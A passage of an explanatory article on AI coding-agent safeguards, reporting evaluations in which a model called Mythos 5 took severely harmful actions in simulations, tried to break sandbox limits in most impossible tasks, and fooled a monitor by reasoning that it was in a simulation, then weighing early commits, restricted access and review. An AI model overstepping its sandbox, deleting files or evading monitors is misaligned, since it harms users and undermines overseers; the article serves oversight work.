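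AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being vigilant. It also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered "quickly enough" as models became more capable. This resembles what Vaughan described, because AISI had made the decision openly and kept to it after circumstances changed.

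AISI also responded in both ways. It improved the security of its tests, which AISI (2026) says must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected, and separately investigated the model's conduct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even if the model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a simulation.

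It is less clear how far newer models have been repaired. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better. The models may have been trained better, or they may be more aware that they are being tested, in which case the fault might only look repaired. Newer models aren't always better, either. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

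Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but it also simulated everyday software and data tasks that an agent couldn't finish without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get past those limits in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Although the tasks were deliberately impossible, these results give developers who use coding agents some reason to care.

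### Five questions about a safeguard

A team can use five questions to check whether a safeguard is only protecting it or is also hiding a fault:

- **Does anybody record the mistake?** A log of near misses is enough to start with.
- **Does the record reach somebody who can repair the fault?** This could be a colleague who can change the test settings or an engineer at the vendor. That person also has to take it seriously, as Anthropic's dismissed warnings show.
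- **Would the mistake recur without the safeguard?** The team can find out by giving the agent the same task on an isolated copy.
- **Does the safeguard cover the worst version of the mistake?** One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in its most serious incident, because the model's reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.
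- **Who bears the cost?** A fault is likely to last longer if the people who suffer from it can't repair it and the people who can repair it don't suffer.

For three common habits, the answers would typically be as follows:

| Question | Early commits | Restricted access | Added review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anybody record the mistake? | Usually not, since restoring a file adds nothing to the history | Yes, if the system logs refused requests | Yes, if the reviewer comments instead of quietly fixing the code |
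| Does the record reach somebody who can repair it? | Only if the developer reports it | The team may see it, but the vendor may not | The author sees it, but the vendor may not |
| Would the mistake recur without the safeguard? | Yes | Yes, if the agent got the access back | Yes |
| Does it cover the worst version? | No, it can't recover a database or a leaked password | Mostly, if the agent can't find another credential | No, it can't undo damage done before the review |
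| Who bears the cost? | The developer, who loses a few minutes | The team, which has to set limits and deal with blocked work | The reviewer, who may not have chosen to use an agent |

Early commits are the most likely of the three to hide a fault, because recovering from a mistake takes less time than reporting it. The shop's developer could keep a record of exactly what the agent did by saving its version on a spare branch before restoring her own. She needn't do this for every mistake. Barkett and colleagues point out that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant handled small problems informally because they couldn't treat each one as a potential crisis. It makes sense to report mistakes that keep recurring, or that would be serious somewhere else. The deletion of old_orders.csv is both, since the agent has done it before and could do the same to a file with no copy.

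Restricting an agent's access gives the best protection against the worst mistakes, but it can make the agent look more obedient than it is. If the agent keeps requesting access to the customer database and the system keeps refusing, the team will have no incidents. The refused requests are the only sign that something is wrong, so somebody should read them.

Added review leaves a better record, but it often shifts work to somebody else. Reviewers could label comments about an agent's conduct, such as a broken rule, so that the team can count them and send the recurring ones to the vendor. An open-source maintainer who reviews code from a stranger's agent is in a weaker position, because the stranger chose the agent and another company trained the model.
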